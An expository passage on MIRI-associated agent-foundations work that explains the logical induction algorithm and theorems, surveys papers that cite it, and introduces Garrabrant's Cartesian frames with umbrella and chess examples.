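A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two sentences is true but can't settle which. A trader that buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents spends $5. Once the process has released the proof, these shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) identifies this use of worlds as the difference between logical induction and a simple prediction market on what will be proved. In a simple prediction market, a sentence that the axioms can't settle and its negation would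 both be worthless, because neither would ever pay out. In a logical inductor, their prices approach a total of $1.

### Why trading strategies must be continuous

The algorithm sets its prices based on what the traders will do, but what the traders do depends on the prices. This circularity can cause a problem when a sentence refers to its own price, such as "my price today is below 50 cents". The sentence is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy it, and false at any other price, so they should sell. A trader that buys one share at any price below 50 cents and otherwise sells one share will trade at every possible price, so the market never clears.

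Garrabrant and colleagues rule out such traders by requiring strategies to be continuous, so a tiny change in price can cause only a tiny change in the order. A continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must place no order at some price in between. In effect, traders receive prices only to a limited precision.

Reflective oracles avoid a similar paradox by answering at random, but a logical inductor doesn't need to. If it prices a new sentence of this kind every day, its prices approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can determine whether they are above or below 50 cents. If the sentences mention 80 cents instead, the prices approach 80 cents.

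### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm begins by listing the efficient traders. No program can reliably determine which other programs are efficient, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a time limit that is a polynomial in the day number, n. On day n, it runs the program for as long as the limit allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trades that day. The list therefore contains all the efficient traders and no others.

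The algorithm then limits how much each trader can lose. It can't work out a trader's largest possible loss from the trader's code, so it makes copies of the trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Before a copy trades, the algorithm checks how much the copy could lose in each plausible world and scales the order down if the loss could exceed the budget. If the original trader would already have lost that budget in some plausible world, the copy stops trading for good. The budget has no effect on a trader whose losses would never have reached it.

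All these copies are combined into one trading firm. The kth trader on the list joins on day k, and the firm multiplies the orders of its copy with budget b by

2^(−k−b).

The third trader's copy with a budget of $2 therefore trades at 1/32 of its normal size. With these weights, the firm can never lose more than $2, even though it has infinitely many members. It also gets a fixed share of every member's winnings, so if any efficient trader could make unlimited profits, the firm could too. The algorithm therefore only has to prevent the firm from making unlimited profits.

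To do this, it looks for prices at which the firm has nothing to gain. Imagine adjusting the price of each sentence by the rule

new price = old price + number of shares the firm wants to buy,

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. Selling counts as buying a negative number of shares. Adding shares to a price makes no economic sense, but the rule is useful because it is continuous and always gives valid prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that any such rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm doesn't want to trade a sentence unless it is buying at a full dollar or selling for nothing, and neither can make a profit.

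The exact fixed point may involve numbers that a computer can't write down. The algorithm therefore searches through lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The firm's total gains are then less than a dollar, so it can't exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader can.

### A worked example with the digits of π

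Garrabrant and colleagues choose digits of π that are hard to compute by setting their positions with the Ackermann function, which soon grows too fast for any efficient program to keep up. The sentence for day n is "The digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7." They assume that a tenth of these digits are 7s and that no efficient method can pick out a group of them in which 7s are more or less common. The theorem doesn't prove the second assumption for π.

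Suppose the market opens at 0.30 and each new sentence also starts at 0.30. A trader sells one share, receives 30 cents, and will owe a dollar if the digit is a 7. Over a hundred sales it receives $30 and pays out about $10, a gain of about 20 cents a share. It waits for the deductive process to settle each digit before selling again, so an open sale can never cost it more than 70 cents. It may lose money on an early run of 7s, but in the long run its losses are limited while its profits grow without limit. A market that keeps returning to 0.30 forever therefore fails the criterion.

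The same goes for any price above 0.10 by a fixed margin. If the price is repeatedly below 0.10 by a fixed margin, a trader that buys will profit instead. The price for each day's new sentence must therefore approach 0.10. When the deductive process settles a digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to 0 or 1.

A simplified firm with two members shows how the algorithm reaches 0.10. At any price p between 0.10 and 0.50, one member sells p − 0.10 shares a day, and the other, which overestimates the number of 7s, buys 0.50 − p shares. At a price of 0.30, one sells 0.20 shares and the other buys 0.20. The firm's total order is then zero, so 0.30 is a fixed point.

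But the buyer is paying 30 cents for shares that are worth 10 cents on average, and its losses go to the seller. As the buyer runs out of money, the budget rule shrinks its orders, and the price falls towards the true frequency. When the buyer's orders are a third of their original size, the firm's orders balance at a price of 0.20. At a ninth of the original size the price is 0.14, and at a thirty-ninth it is 0.11.

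### What logical inductors learn

Most of the paper's proofs show that an efficient trader could make unlimited profits if the market lacked some good property. For example, a price that kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents would let a trader buy low and sell high forever. The price of every sentence must therefore eventually settle.

The final prices are coherent in the ordinary sense. Theorems end up at 1, contradictions end up at 0, and if one sentence implies another, the first sentence's final price is no higher than the second's. An algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 also becomes coherent in the limit, and a much simpler program could eventually price every theorem at 1 by keeping each sentence at 0 until someone proves it. Garrabrant and colleagues see the main advantage of logical induction in how it prices sentences before they are proved.

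The theorem on timely learning is about sequences of true sentences that are easy to write down but may be very hard to prove. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The nth sentence is the claim that it does so on input n. Running the program will eventually prove that sentence, perhaps millions of days after day n, but the sentence's price on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. If these prices kept falling below 0.95, a trader could buy at that price, wait for the proof, collect at least five cents a share and start again. The inductor learns the pattern, much as the mathematician G. H. Hardy might have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

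A logical inductor also learns how sentences are related, even when it can't tell which are true. For example, it may be unable to predict whether the slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2, but its prices for the three claims will still approach a total of 1.

Calibration means that about 80 percent of the sentences priced near 0.80 should turn out to be true. The theorem guarantees this for sequences that the axioms can settle, provided that the proportion of true sentences approaches a fixed value. This condition is necessary even for very good reasoners. Suppose that sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that each block is all true or all false depending on its own unpredictable digit of π. A price of 0.50 is right for every sentence. But after a block of a billion true sentences, almost everything the reasoner priced at 0.50 has been true, so it looks badly calibrated.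 In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion will repeatedly return close to the price.

A reasoner can also easily fake calibration by assigning probability 0.80 to some sentences it is certain are true, to make up for worse guesses at the same probability. A stronger theorem addresses this by showing that no efficient method can pick out sentences whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low, again provided that the proportion of true sentences converges.

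Self-trust is about how a reasoner views its own future beliefs. Very roughly, if a logical inductor assumes that it will later give a sentence a probability above 95 percent, it should give the sentence at least 95 percent now. Kurt Gödel's work showed that formal proof systems can't fully trust themselves in a comparable way. The self-trust theorem avoids the paradoxes by using a gradual threshold for the future probability. One paradoxical example is the sentence "this sentence's future probability will be below 50 percent". If the inductor assumes that the future probability will be 50 percent or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor should ignore its future opinion, and the theorem allows it to.

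Another group of theorems is about sentences that the axioms can't settle. The final price of such a sentence is always strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, and so on. It would spend no more than a dollar in total, and in some plausible world its shares would be worth an unlimited amount.

Peano arithmetic can't prove or disprove its own consistency. A logical inductor becomes confident that no contradiction will appear within any number of steps that a program can compute, but it never becomes certain that no contradiction exists at all.

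### No useful limit on speed

In these theorems, "timely" means only that the price of the nth sentence on day n is accurate from some day onwards, and that day may be extremely far away. A related theorem shows how little the criterion constrains prices on any particular day. If someone set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor, because traders could make only a finite profit from the mistake.

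No improvement to the algorithm can fix this completely. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem, a day after which its price will stay above a chosen level such as 0.99. If a program could do this for every level below 1, it could also tell whether any given sentence is a theorem, by searching for a proof while checking the price each day. If the sentence is a theorem, the search would eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its final price is below 1, so the price would eventually be below one of the levels after the day calculated for that level, which would show that no proof exists. But Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every sentence.

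The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. It tests long lists of possible prices against every combination of true and false for the sentences being traded, and each extra sentence doubles the number of combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal", and they don't give a formula for it because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They compare their method with Solomonoff induction, which is also impractical but inspired useful ways of combining many predictors. They hope logical induction will lead to practical methods too, but none of these theorems shows that it will.

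The paper lists seventeen properties that earlier writers wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, and logical induction has twelve of them. Garrabrant and colleagues designed it only so that a program can compute it and efficient traders can't exploit it. The other ten properties follow from those two. This is their main argument that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is.

One of the remaining five is that confidence in a general statement should approach certainty as the reasoner checks more of its cases. Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can have both this property and some of those that logical inductors have. Logical induction also isn't efficient and doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about. The paper leaves open how well logical induction handles the last two, which are reasoning about impossible situations and giving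 a new theory credit for explaining old evidence.

### Should the criterion cover every deductive process?

Some researchers who work on logical induction think that Garrabrant and colleagues defined it too narrowly. The criterion tests a market against only one deductive process, so a market can meet it even if the same method would fail for another. A designer could in principle build in knowledge of what the first process will release, and the market would not have to learn it. These researchers think the definition should instead require a method that sets prices from whatever a process has released so far and succeeds for every process.

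The published algorithm already does this. The existence theorem covers any deductive process, and on day n the algorithm uses only the sentences released by that day. It therefore learns about whichever theory the theorems it receives come from, such as arithmetic or set theory. The objection is a good reason to change the definition, but it doesn't weaken the main result.

A related puzzle is that a market using the perfect final prices from the first day would fail the criterion. Shares in any sentence that the axioms refute would be free, so each day a trader could take a growing number of shares in a false sentence that the process hasn't refuted yet. Because those shares would be worth a great deal in some world that is still plausible, the trader would count as exploiting the market even though it never made any money.

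A looser criterion can accept constant prices like these. Sam Eisenstat reportedly did most of the work on an unpublished proof that any method that meets the looser criterion for every process also meets the original one, so the choice between them hardly matters.

### The preprint and the TARK paper

Garrabrant and colleagues posted the full paper on arXiv in September 2016 and last revised it there in December 2020. It is more than 120 pages long, including about fifty pages of appendices that contain most of the proofs. When MIRI announced the paper, it said that a work this large must still contain mistakes and asked readers to report them. MIRI also kept a copy on its own website that would generally be more up to date than the arXiv version.

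In October 2016, someone on a public forum asked MIRI whether the logical induction paper would appear at a conference or in a journal. A staff member replied that it was being submitted to journals, but no journal appears to have published it.

The peer-reviewed version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, has the same five authors. It appeared at TARK in 2017 and was published in *Electronic Proceedings in Theoretical Computer Science* (volume 251, pages 221–235). The term "logical non-omniscience" in the new title is familiar to TARK's audience, since epistemic logicians have long studied reasoners who don't know every consequence of what they know. The paper adds a comparison with that field's models of how such reasoners change their beliefs, and describes the way a logical inductor updates its beliefs as "not very transparent".

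The TARK paper defines markets, deductive processes and the criterion, and it describes traders less formally than the preprint does. It states that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process. It also presents some of the theorems, including those on coherence in the limit, learning ahead of proof, and self-trust, and sketches the idea behind the proof for a few of them. It lists only the twelve desirable properties that logical inductors satisfy and omits the five others listed in the preprint.

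The TARK paper leaves out the proofs and the construction of a logical inductor, citing lack of space in a note at the start that refers readers to the preprint. TARK's reviewers may have read the preprint too, but the peer-reviewed text doesn't contain the trading firm, the budgets or the fixed-point argument. Readers who want to check that logical inductors exist therefore need the preprint, which no journal has published.

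## Who has built on logical induction?

Researchers in several fields have cited logical induction, but few have done new mathematics with it. Searches of arXiv in December 2026 found eight papers, from 2017 to 2026, that cite the preprint or the TARK paper and discuss the idea. Three of them extend it or use a similar approach to build something new, and five mention it as background. This classification is based on reading the citing passage in all eight papers and the full text of three. The searches did not cover citation databases, philosophy journals or forums, so they almost certainly missed some citing papers.

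### From beliefs to decisions

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose between options. Making it choose the option with the highest expected reward fails when rewards depend on the agent's own choice. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) illustrates this with two options. One pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain 0.5 when run on this same problem, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows it will take the certain 0.5, the other option is worth 1, so it should switch. But if it knows it will take the other option, that option is worth 0, so it should switch back.

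Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that decisions based on a logical inductor run into trouble with counterfactuals, or claims about what reward an option would have given if the agent had taken it. Making the agent sometimes choose at random would help, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a theory of rationality should require that, so they drop counterfactuals instead. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions and gets a reward between 0 and 1 for each option it takes. The theory doesn't define a reward for options the agent turns down. The agent tries to do well only in the current decision, whatever the effect on later ones.

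The agent makes each decision by auction. The bidders are programs called hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. Each hypothesis has a balance of money and bids either the reward it promises or its whole balance, whichever is smaller. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner then pays its bid and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.8 when the actual reward is 0.5 loses 0.3 each time it wins, so it soon can't afford to bid 0.8.

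A hypothesis that has run out of money might still be right about later decisions, so every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. In round n, for example, hypothesis number i might receive

1 / (n × i²).

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so every hypothesis eventually has enough to bid again, however often it has failed. But the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero. Because no balance falls below zero, the winners' combined losses can't exceed the allowances. Over a million rounds the allowances add up to less than 24, so the agent overestimates its reward by less than 0.000024 per round on average.

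### What the criterion demands

The auction is only one way to build such an agent. The criterion itself doesn't mention auctions or money. An agent is a "boundedly rational inductive agent" if it meets two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by taking the option it recommends, and on those tests the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

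The agent may therefore turn down a better promise forever only if it keeps collecting evidence that such promises are false.

Betting on π shows how the requirements work together. In each round, the agent can take a known amount x or bet on a remote binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. One hypothesis always recommends taking x and promises exactly x. This promise always holds, so the agent can't have grounds for rejecting the hypothesis, and its estimate must be at least x in all but finitely many rounds. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If no efficient method can predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so the estimate must also be at least 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499 and any other value below 0.5.

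The estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of x and 0.5. Since estimates can't exceed rewards in the long run, the agent has to earn that much. To do so, it must bet when x is below 0.5 and take x when x is above 0.5, with increasingly rare exceptions.

The criterion also resolves the paradoxical offer. A hypothesis that recommends the certain 0.5 and promises a reward of 0.5 is always right, so the agent must average at least 0.5 per round. The other option yields nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent takes the certain 0.5 in nearly every round.

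Machine learning researchers often judge this kind of agent by its regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what the best option would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues object to this measure, using a variant of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which the rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option A. Option A pays 0.25 + p/2, and option B pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because B would have paid 1. An agent that minimizes regret always takes B, which brings its regret to zero but earns it only 0.25, the lowest possible reward.

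### What the theory proves

If every hypothesis runs within a certain time limit, the auction exceeds that limit only by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. This is a major advantage over logical induction, because an auction only has to find the highest bid, while logical induction's algorithm has to search for prices that balance every trade at once. As with logical induction, the guarantees apply to the agent's performance in the long run, not in any particular round.

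The agent needs some more computing time than the hypotheses. If it ran within the same limit, a hypothesis could compute the agent's next choice, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this promise without ever testing it, which violates the criterion.

Two other theorems generalize the examples. If an efficient method can always identify an option that pays at least a certain amount, the agent averages at least that amount, so nobody can keep taking its money forever through a series of bad bets. The agent also averages at least as much as any option whose payoffs are random, or look random to every method as fast as the agent.

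According to the last main theorem, two of these agents playing a game round after round can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes steady cooperation, even though each agent cares only about the current round. Learning rules that minimize regret always end in mutual defection in this game.

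The proof gets this result by coordinating when the agents test hypotheses. They cooperate in most rounds, but occasionally one tries an action while the other responds in the way that hurts it most. A hypothesis that predicts a higher reward for defecting is therefore tested only when the opponent also defects, and the reward falls short of the prediction. The theorem shows that agents who are rational in this sense may cooperate, but not that they will, because defecting in almost every round also meets the criterion. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether their agents' play converges to the equilibria of standard game theory.

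Oesterheld and colleagues credit logical induction as part of their inspiration, and in both theories efficient programs with limited budgets compete against one another. But their proofs about decisions don't use any theorem about logical inductors. They only conjecture that a logical inductor combined with random choices could be used to build one of their agents, and they ask whether a stronger criterion could also guarantee coherent beliefs. Demski, one of the three authors, worked at MIRI when the paper appeared at TARK, so it isn't an outside citation. The other two were at Carnegie Mellon University.

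### Sequences and games of proof

Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) is the most direct extension of the mathematics. It applies the method to predicting a sequence of random observations instead of the truth of logical sentences. The incomplete models of the title describe only some features of the data. The market becomes a forecaster and the traders become gamblers, and the forecaster succeeds if no gambler with a finite budget can make an infinite profit. In the appendix, Kosoy develops the theory from the beginning for readers new to logical inductors, and notes that earlier work on "defensive forecasting" had used similar ideas for single yes-or-no events. Kosoy was a research associate at MIRI, so this isn't an outside citation either.

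Kusum returns to incomplete models, using reflective oracles. If a model gives a correct range for the probability of the next bit, the reflective predictor's forecasts approach that range. Kusum's paper lists logical induction in its references but isn't one of the eight, and the proof of this result doesn't use traders.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, by Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and Long Tran-Thanh of the University of Warwick, offers a rival to logical induction. They object that a logical inductor takes a set of axioms as given, whereas an ideal reasoner would trust axioms because they make money on the market. They also object that a logical inductor doesn't use the meaning of "there exists" and "for all", so its prices don't link a general claim to its individual cases as probability theory would.

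In their market, a trader who buys a sentence buys a place in a game between a Verifier and a Falsifier. For example, if the sentence claims that for every number there is a larger prime, the Falsifier names some numbers, the Verifier answers with primes, and a simple calculation shows who has won a dollar. The Verifier can always win by searching for a large enough prime, so the sentence's price must approach $1. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying it cheaply and winning the game.

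Checking ever larger ranges of numbers would not work as well, because a false claim can be true in every finite range. One example is the claim that some whole number is at least as large as all the others. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable way of paying out can settle on the truth for every sentence with four alternating layers of "there exists" and "for all". Their game avoids this limit by rewarding something weaker than truth. A sentence's price approaches $1 if some program playing as Verifier can beat every program playing as Falsifier. The theorem doesn't determine the price of a true sentence for which no such program exists.

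Their proof that no trader can exploit the market follows the same plan as the one for logical induction. But their prices are easier to find, because traders submit a separate order for each sentence and no fixed-point theorem is needed.

### Markets that learn to act

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) deals with reinforcement learning rather than mathematical sentences. The five-page paper appeared in the track for speculative ideas at AAMAS, a major conference on systems of interacting agents. It revives an approach from the 1980s and 1990s in which simple programs bid for the right to act. The winner pays the previous owner of that right, acts, collects any reward, and then receives the next winner's bid. A program that sets up a later success can therefore earn money without receiving the final reward.

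The new proposal divides the world into goods, so that a program only has to value the goods it uses. For example, if a program can turn an extra unit of ore into two units of steel, and steel sells for $3 a unit, the program should offer up to $6 for the ore. Working out input prices from output prices uses the same calculus as backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that a market can reproduce the output of a simple neural network, although it would learn differently. They report no experiments and acknowledge that trying out huge numbers of programs is much less efficient than backpropagation.

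The paper's review of related work cites logical induction and the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues as evidence that markets are good models of reasoners with limited resources. Its list of future work includes generalizing the guarantees of both theories to the new markets. The paper uses no theorem about logical inductors, so it belongs with the background citations.

*Against a Universal Trading Strategy* (Svozil, 2026) looks related to logical induction but does not cite it. It proves that for every trading program there is a computable sequence of prices on which the program never profits. The market simulates the program, lowers the price whenever the program is about to buy, and raises it whenever the program is about to sell. Each such market defeats one particular trader, and another trader programmed with the price rule could double its money at every step. A logical inductor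 has to handle all efficient traders at once, but it only has to keep their profits from growing without limit.

Karl Svozil, a physicist at TU Wien, revised the paper in October 2026 under the title *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*. The revision includes an outside citation of the 2015 paper on reflective oracles, but only as background. It presents the oracles as a way for a trader and a market to reason about each other consistently.

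### Formal epistemology

Formal epistemologists, who study belief and evidence with mathematical tools, seem a natural audience for logical induction. One of their standard puzzles is the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Albert Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explained it. The explanation strongly supported the theory, but in textbook probability theory, a fact that is already certain can't raise the probability of anything. The philosopher Daniel Garber suggested that the new evidence was the discovery that the theory logically implies the fact. Working out how much such a discovery should count would require a theory of logical uncertainty.

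*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* cites Garber's work, but there is little sign that philosophers have cited logical induction. An arXiv search for uses of logical induction in formal epistemology returned only MIRI's own papers. Philosophers publish mainly in journals, so the search is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

Stronger evidence comes from a paper that addresses almost the same question without citing logical induction. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) starts from two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of a theory of inductive reasoning. Such a theory should assign probabilities to sentences in a language rich enough for science, and people should be able to work those probabilities out. A well-known 1982 framework gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1, so the sentences of arithmetic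 with probability 1 are exactly the true ones. A formula of arithmetic that defined the probabilities would therefore also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that.

Mercier and colleagues then require certainty only about what the axioms prove. This makes the probabilities definable, but still no program can compute them. Logical induction offers a way to work within this constraint, because a program can compute its prices on any given day, and they become fully coherent only in the limit. The paper's reference list has no entry for Garrabrant.

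### Heuristic arguments and machine learning

Mathematicians often make good guesses by assuming that two things are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether a general procedure could make such guesses. Their "heuristic estimator" would estimate a mathematical quantity from a set of arguments about it, and new arguments could change the estimate.

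*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This resembles the theorem that no efficient method can pick out sentences that a logical inductor consistently prices too high or too low. However, the paper uses none of the theorems about logical induction and cites it only to draw a contrast: a logical inductor gives more weight to methods that have done well so far, whereas a heuristic estimator is supposed to reason from the arguments themselves.

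*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies a similar idea to AI systems that predict events. If a system gives a 60 percent chance to an event and 60 percent to its opposite, a trader can make a guaranteed profit by betting against it. The paper uses this kind of profit to measure inconsistency, and a procedure called ArbitrageForecaster adjusts the predictions to make them more consistent. This applies the Dutch book argument, but ArbitrageForecaster doesn't involve a logical inductor.

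### How the citations divide

The three remaining papers cite logical induction as background:

- *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses programs that cooperate only if they can prove that their opponent will cooperate. It presents logical induction as a way for such a program to have a degree of confidence before it finds a proof.
- *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), co-written by Andrew Critch, one of the inventors of logical induction, calls for improvements to the theory. It notes that the theory puts no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can do and doesn't estimate how much computation a task needs.
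- Demski and Garrabrant describe logical induction as an early attempt at a version of Solomonoff induction that covers mathematical uncertainty.

| Paper | Field | Use of logical induction | Outside citation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting using incomplete models* | Learning theory | Generalizes the method | No |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | Decision and game theory | Adapts the idea to decisions | No |
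| *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* | Logic and prediction markets | Builds a rival market | Yes |
| Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh | Reinforcement learning | Background | Yes |
| *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* | Heuristic reasoning | Background | Yes |
| *Math for AI safety* | Survey for mathematicians | Background | Yes |
| *ARCHES* | AI safety research agenda | Background | No |
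| Demski and Garrabrant | Agent foundations | Background | No |

Four of the eight citing papers came from outside MIRI's circle, and the same two researchers at Warwick wrote two of those. Three of the eight make substantial use of logical induction, but only one of them, the Warwick pair's paper on a rival market, came from outside the circle. Researchers have adopted the market and the style of argument that goes with it, but none of the eight papers cites a theorem about logical inductors as a step in a new proof.

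## Where did Cartesian frames appear, and who has taken them up?

Garrabrant designed Cartesian frames to describe what an agent could do, and how that changes when someone redraws the boundary between the agent and its environment. Unlike reflective oracles and logical induction, they don't deal with what an agent believes. They have no probabilities or utilities, and they don't predict or recommend any choice.

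### What an agent can ensure and prevent

A Cartesian frame over a set of worlds W is a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options and E is the set of the environment's options. The dot stands for a function from A × E to W, so a · e is the world that results when the agent takes option a and the environment takes option e. A small frame fits in a table, with a row for each agent option and a column for each environment option. In the umbrella example from *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, u and n stand for "umbrella" and "no umbrella", and r and s for "rain" and "sun":

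| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

A fact about the world corresponds to the set of worlds where it is true, so "the agent has an umbrella" is the set {ur, us}. The agent can ensure a fact if some row contains only worlds from that set. It can prevent a fact if some row contains no worlds from it. It controls a fact if it can do both.

In this table the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It can neither ensure nor prevent rain, because each row has one rainy world and one sunny one. "The agent gets wet" is the set {nr}, which the agent can prevent by taking the umbrella but can't ensure, because the sun may come out.

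Most models of agents start from a fixed list of outputs, so the modeler has to decide whether a speaker's output is the mouth movements or the words. This choice matters less under Garrabrant's definition, because an agent that can ensure a fact can also ensure everything that follows from it.

### Observing and controlling

Now suppose the agent can see the weather before it leaves home. It gains two options:

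| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | nr | us |

By definition, an agent observes a fact if it can make its behaviour depend on that fact in any way it likes. More exactly, for any two of its options, a₀ and a₁, it must also have an option that gives the same world as a₀ whenever the fact is true in the resulting world, and the same world as a₁ whenever the fact is false. The agent in the larger table observes whether it is raining, but the agent in the smaller table doesn't, because it has no option to take the umbrella only in the rain.

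No agent can both observe and control the same fact, provided the environment has at least one option. Suppose an agent could control whether it has an umbrella and also observe whether it has one. It would then need the option "if I have an umbrella, leave it at home, and if I don't, take it". If the agent ended up with an umbrella, it would have left it at home, and if it ended up without one, it would have taken it. Such an option can't exist, so the environment alone must settle any fact that the agent observes.

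This has the odd consequence that a bystander with only one option counts as observing everything, because it has no different options to choose between. It also means that an agent that picks the world by itself observes nothing. Garrabrant accepts both results on the grounds that the theory is about which choices are available, not what the agent knows.

Control can also disappear for reasons that seem irrelevant. Garrabrant adds a third column to the larger table, in which a meteor hits the Earth before the agent is born. Every row now includes the meteor world, so the agent can ensure a fact only if it is true in that world and prevent it only if it is false there. Since the agent can't do both for any fact, it controls nothing, not even its umbrella. Garrabrant's "assume" operation deletes the meteor column and restores the agent's control.

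The definition doesn't include time either, but the conflict between observing and controlling suggests a way to recover it. In a chess game between Alice and Bob, each of Alice's options is a complete strategy for the whole game. She can't observe Bob's first move in this frame, because her own first move can't depend on it. If we reassign her first move to the environment, the frame describes the rest of her decisions, and Bob's first move becomes observable. As the game goes on, Alice can observe more of Bob's moves but no longer controls the moves she has already made.

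### Agents inside agents

Garrabrant wanted a theory in which an agent can be part of another agent. Standard game theory doesn't provide this, because it treats the players as separate. Comparing two frames over the same worlds requires a way to translate between them. A morphism from a frame (A, E, ·) to a frame (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that for every a in A and f in F

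g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f).

The function g translates the first agent's options into the second agent's, and h translates the second environment's options into the first environment's. The equation requires that translating the agent's option with g lead to the same world as translating the environment's option with h.

The shortest definition of a subagent uses a frame called ⊥, in which the agent can pick any world and the environment has only one option. A frame C is a subagent of a frame D if every morphism from C to ⊥ consists of a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. Garrabrant conceded in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), that this definition is opaque. But a morphism from C to ⊥ amounts to a choice of one of C's environment options, so the definition means that in every situation C's agent can face, its choice affects the world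 through a choice that D's agent could have made.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the only two worlds are "pressed", which results if either of them presses, and "not pressed". As a team, they decide which world results. In Alice's own frame, Bob is part of the environment. Her choice determines what the team does if Bob doesn't press, and makes no difference if he does. Any effect her choice has on the world comes through the team's choice, so she is a subagent of the team.

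In the theory, Alice is a multiplicative subagent because the team's options come from combining its members' options. An additive subagent is more like the same agent after a commitment. If Alice is deciding whether to cook or go to a restaurant and commits to going out, the additive subagent is Alice with only the restaurant left to choose.

Alice's and Bob's frames don't contain enough information to reconstruct the team, because both are consistent with a third person, Charlie, who might also press the button. The problem disappears if the worlds record who pressed the button, so the relationship between a team and its members depends on how much detail the description includes.

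### An old structure with a new interpretation

Cartesian frames are identical to Chu spaces, an existing object in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. Garrabrant said from the start that the frames were not a new mathematical object. Samson Abramsky's *Big Toy Models* (2009) traces Chu spaces to a more general construction that Po-Hsiang Chu described in 1979, in an appendix to a monograph by Michael Barr.

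Garrabrant could therefore use a set of existing operations. One swaps the agent and the environment by exchanging the table's rows and columns. Another combines two agents into one that can use any option available to either, and a third combines them into one that can do whatever the two could do as a team. These operations closely match those of linear logic, a logic that tracks how often a proof uses each assumption.

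Even the connection with choice and strategy has precedents. Yves Lafont and Thomas Streicher studied Chu spaces over a set under the name "games", according to *Chu representations of categories related to constructive mathematics* (2021). Abramsky cites a 2004 application of Chu spaces to game theory, and *A mosaic of Chu spaces and Channel Theory* (2018) lists decision theory among the many fields that already used Chu spaces.

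Garrabrant contributed the interpretation and the questions that follow from it, such as when one agent is part of another and what an agent can observe. Cartesian frames offer less to a category theorist looking for new structures than to a philosopher looking for a precise account of agency.

### From forum posts to a preprint

Garrabrant published the theory as a sequence of twelve posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum between 22 October and 11 November 2020, accompanied by two online talks and weekly office hours. In the first post, Garrabrant asked for collaborators and hoped that a fair number of people on the two forums would come to use Cartesian frames as readily as the usual model, in which an agent and its environment take turns sending signals to each other.

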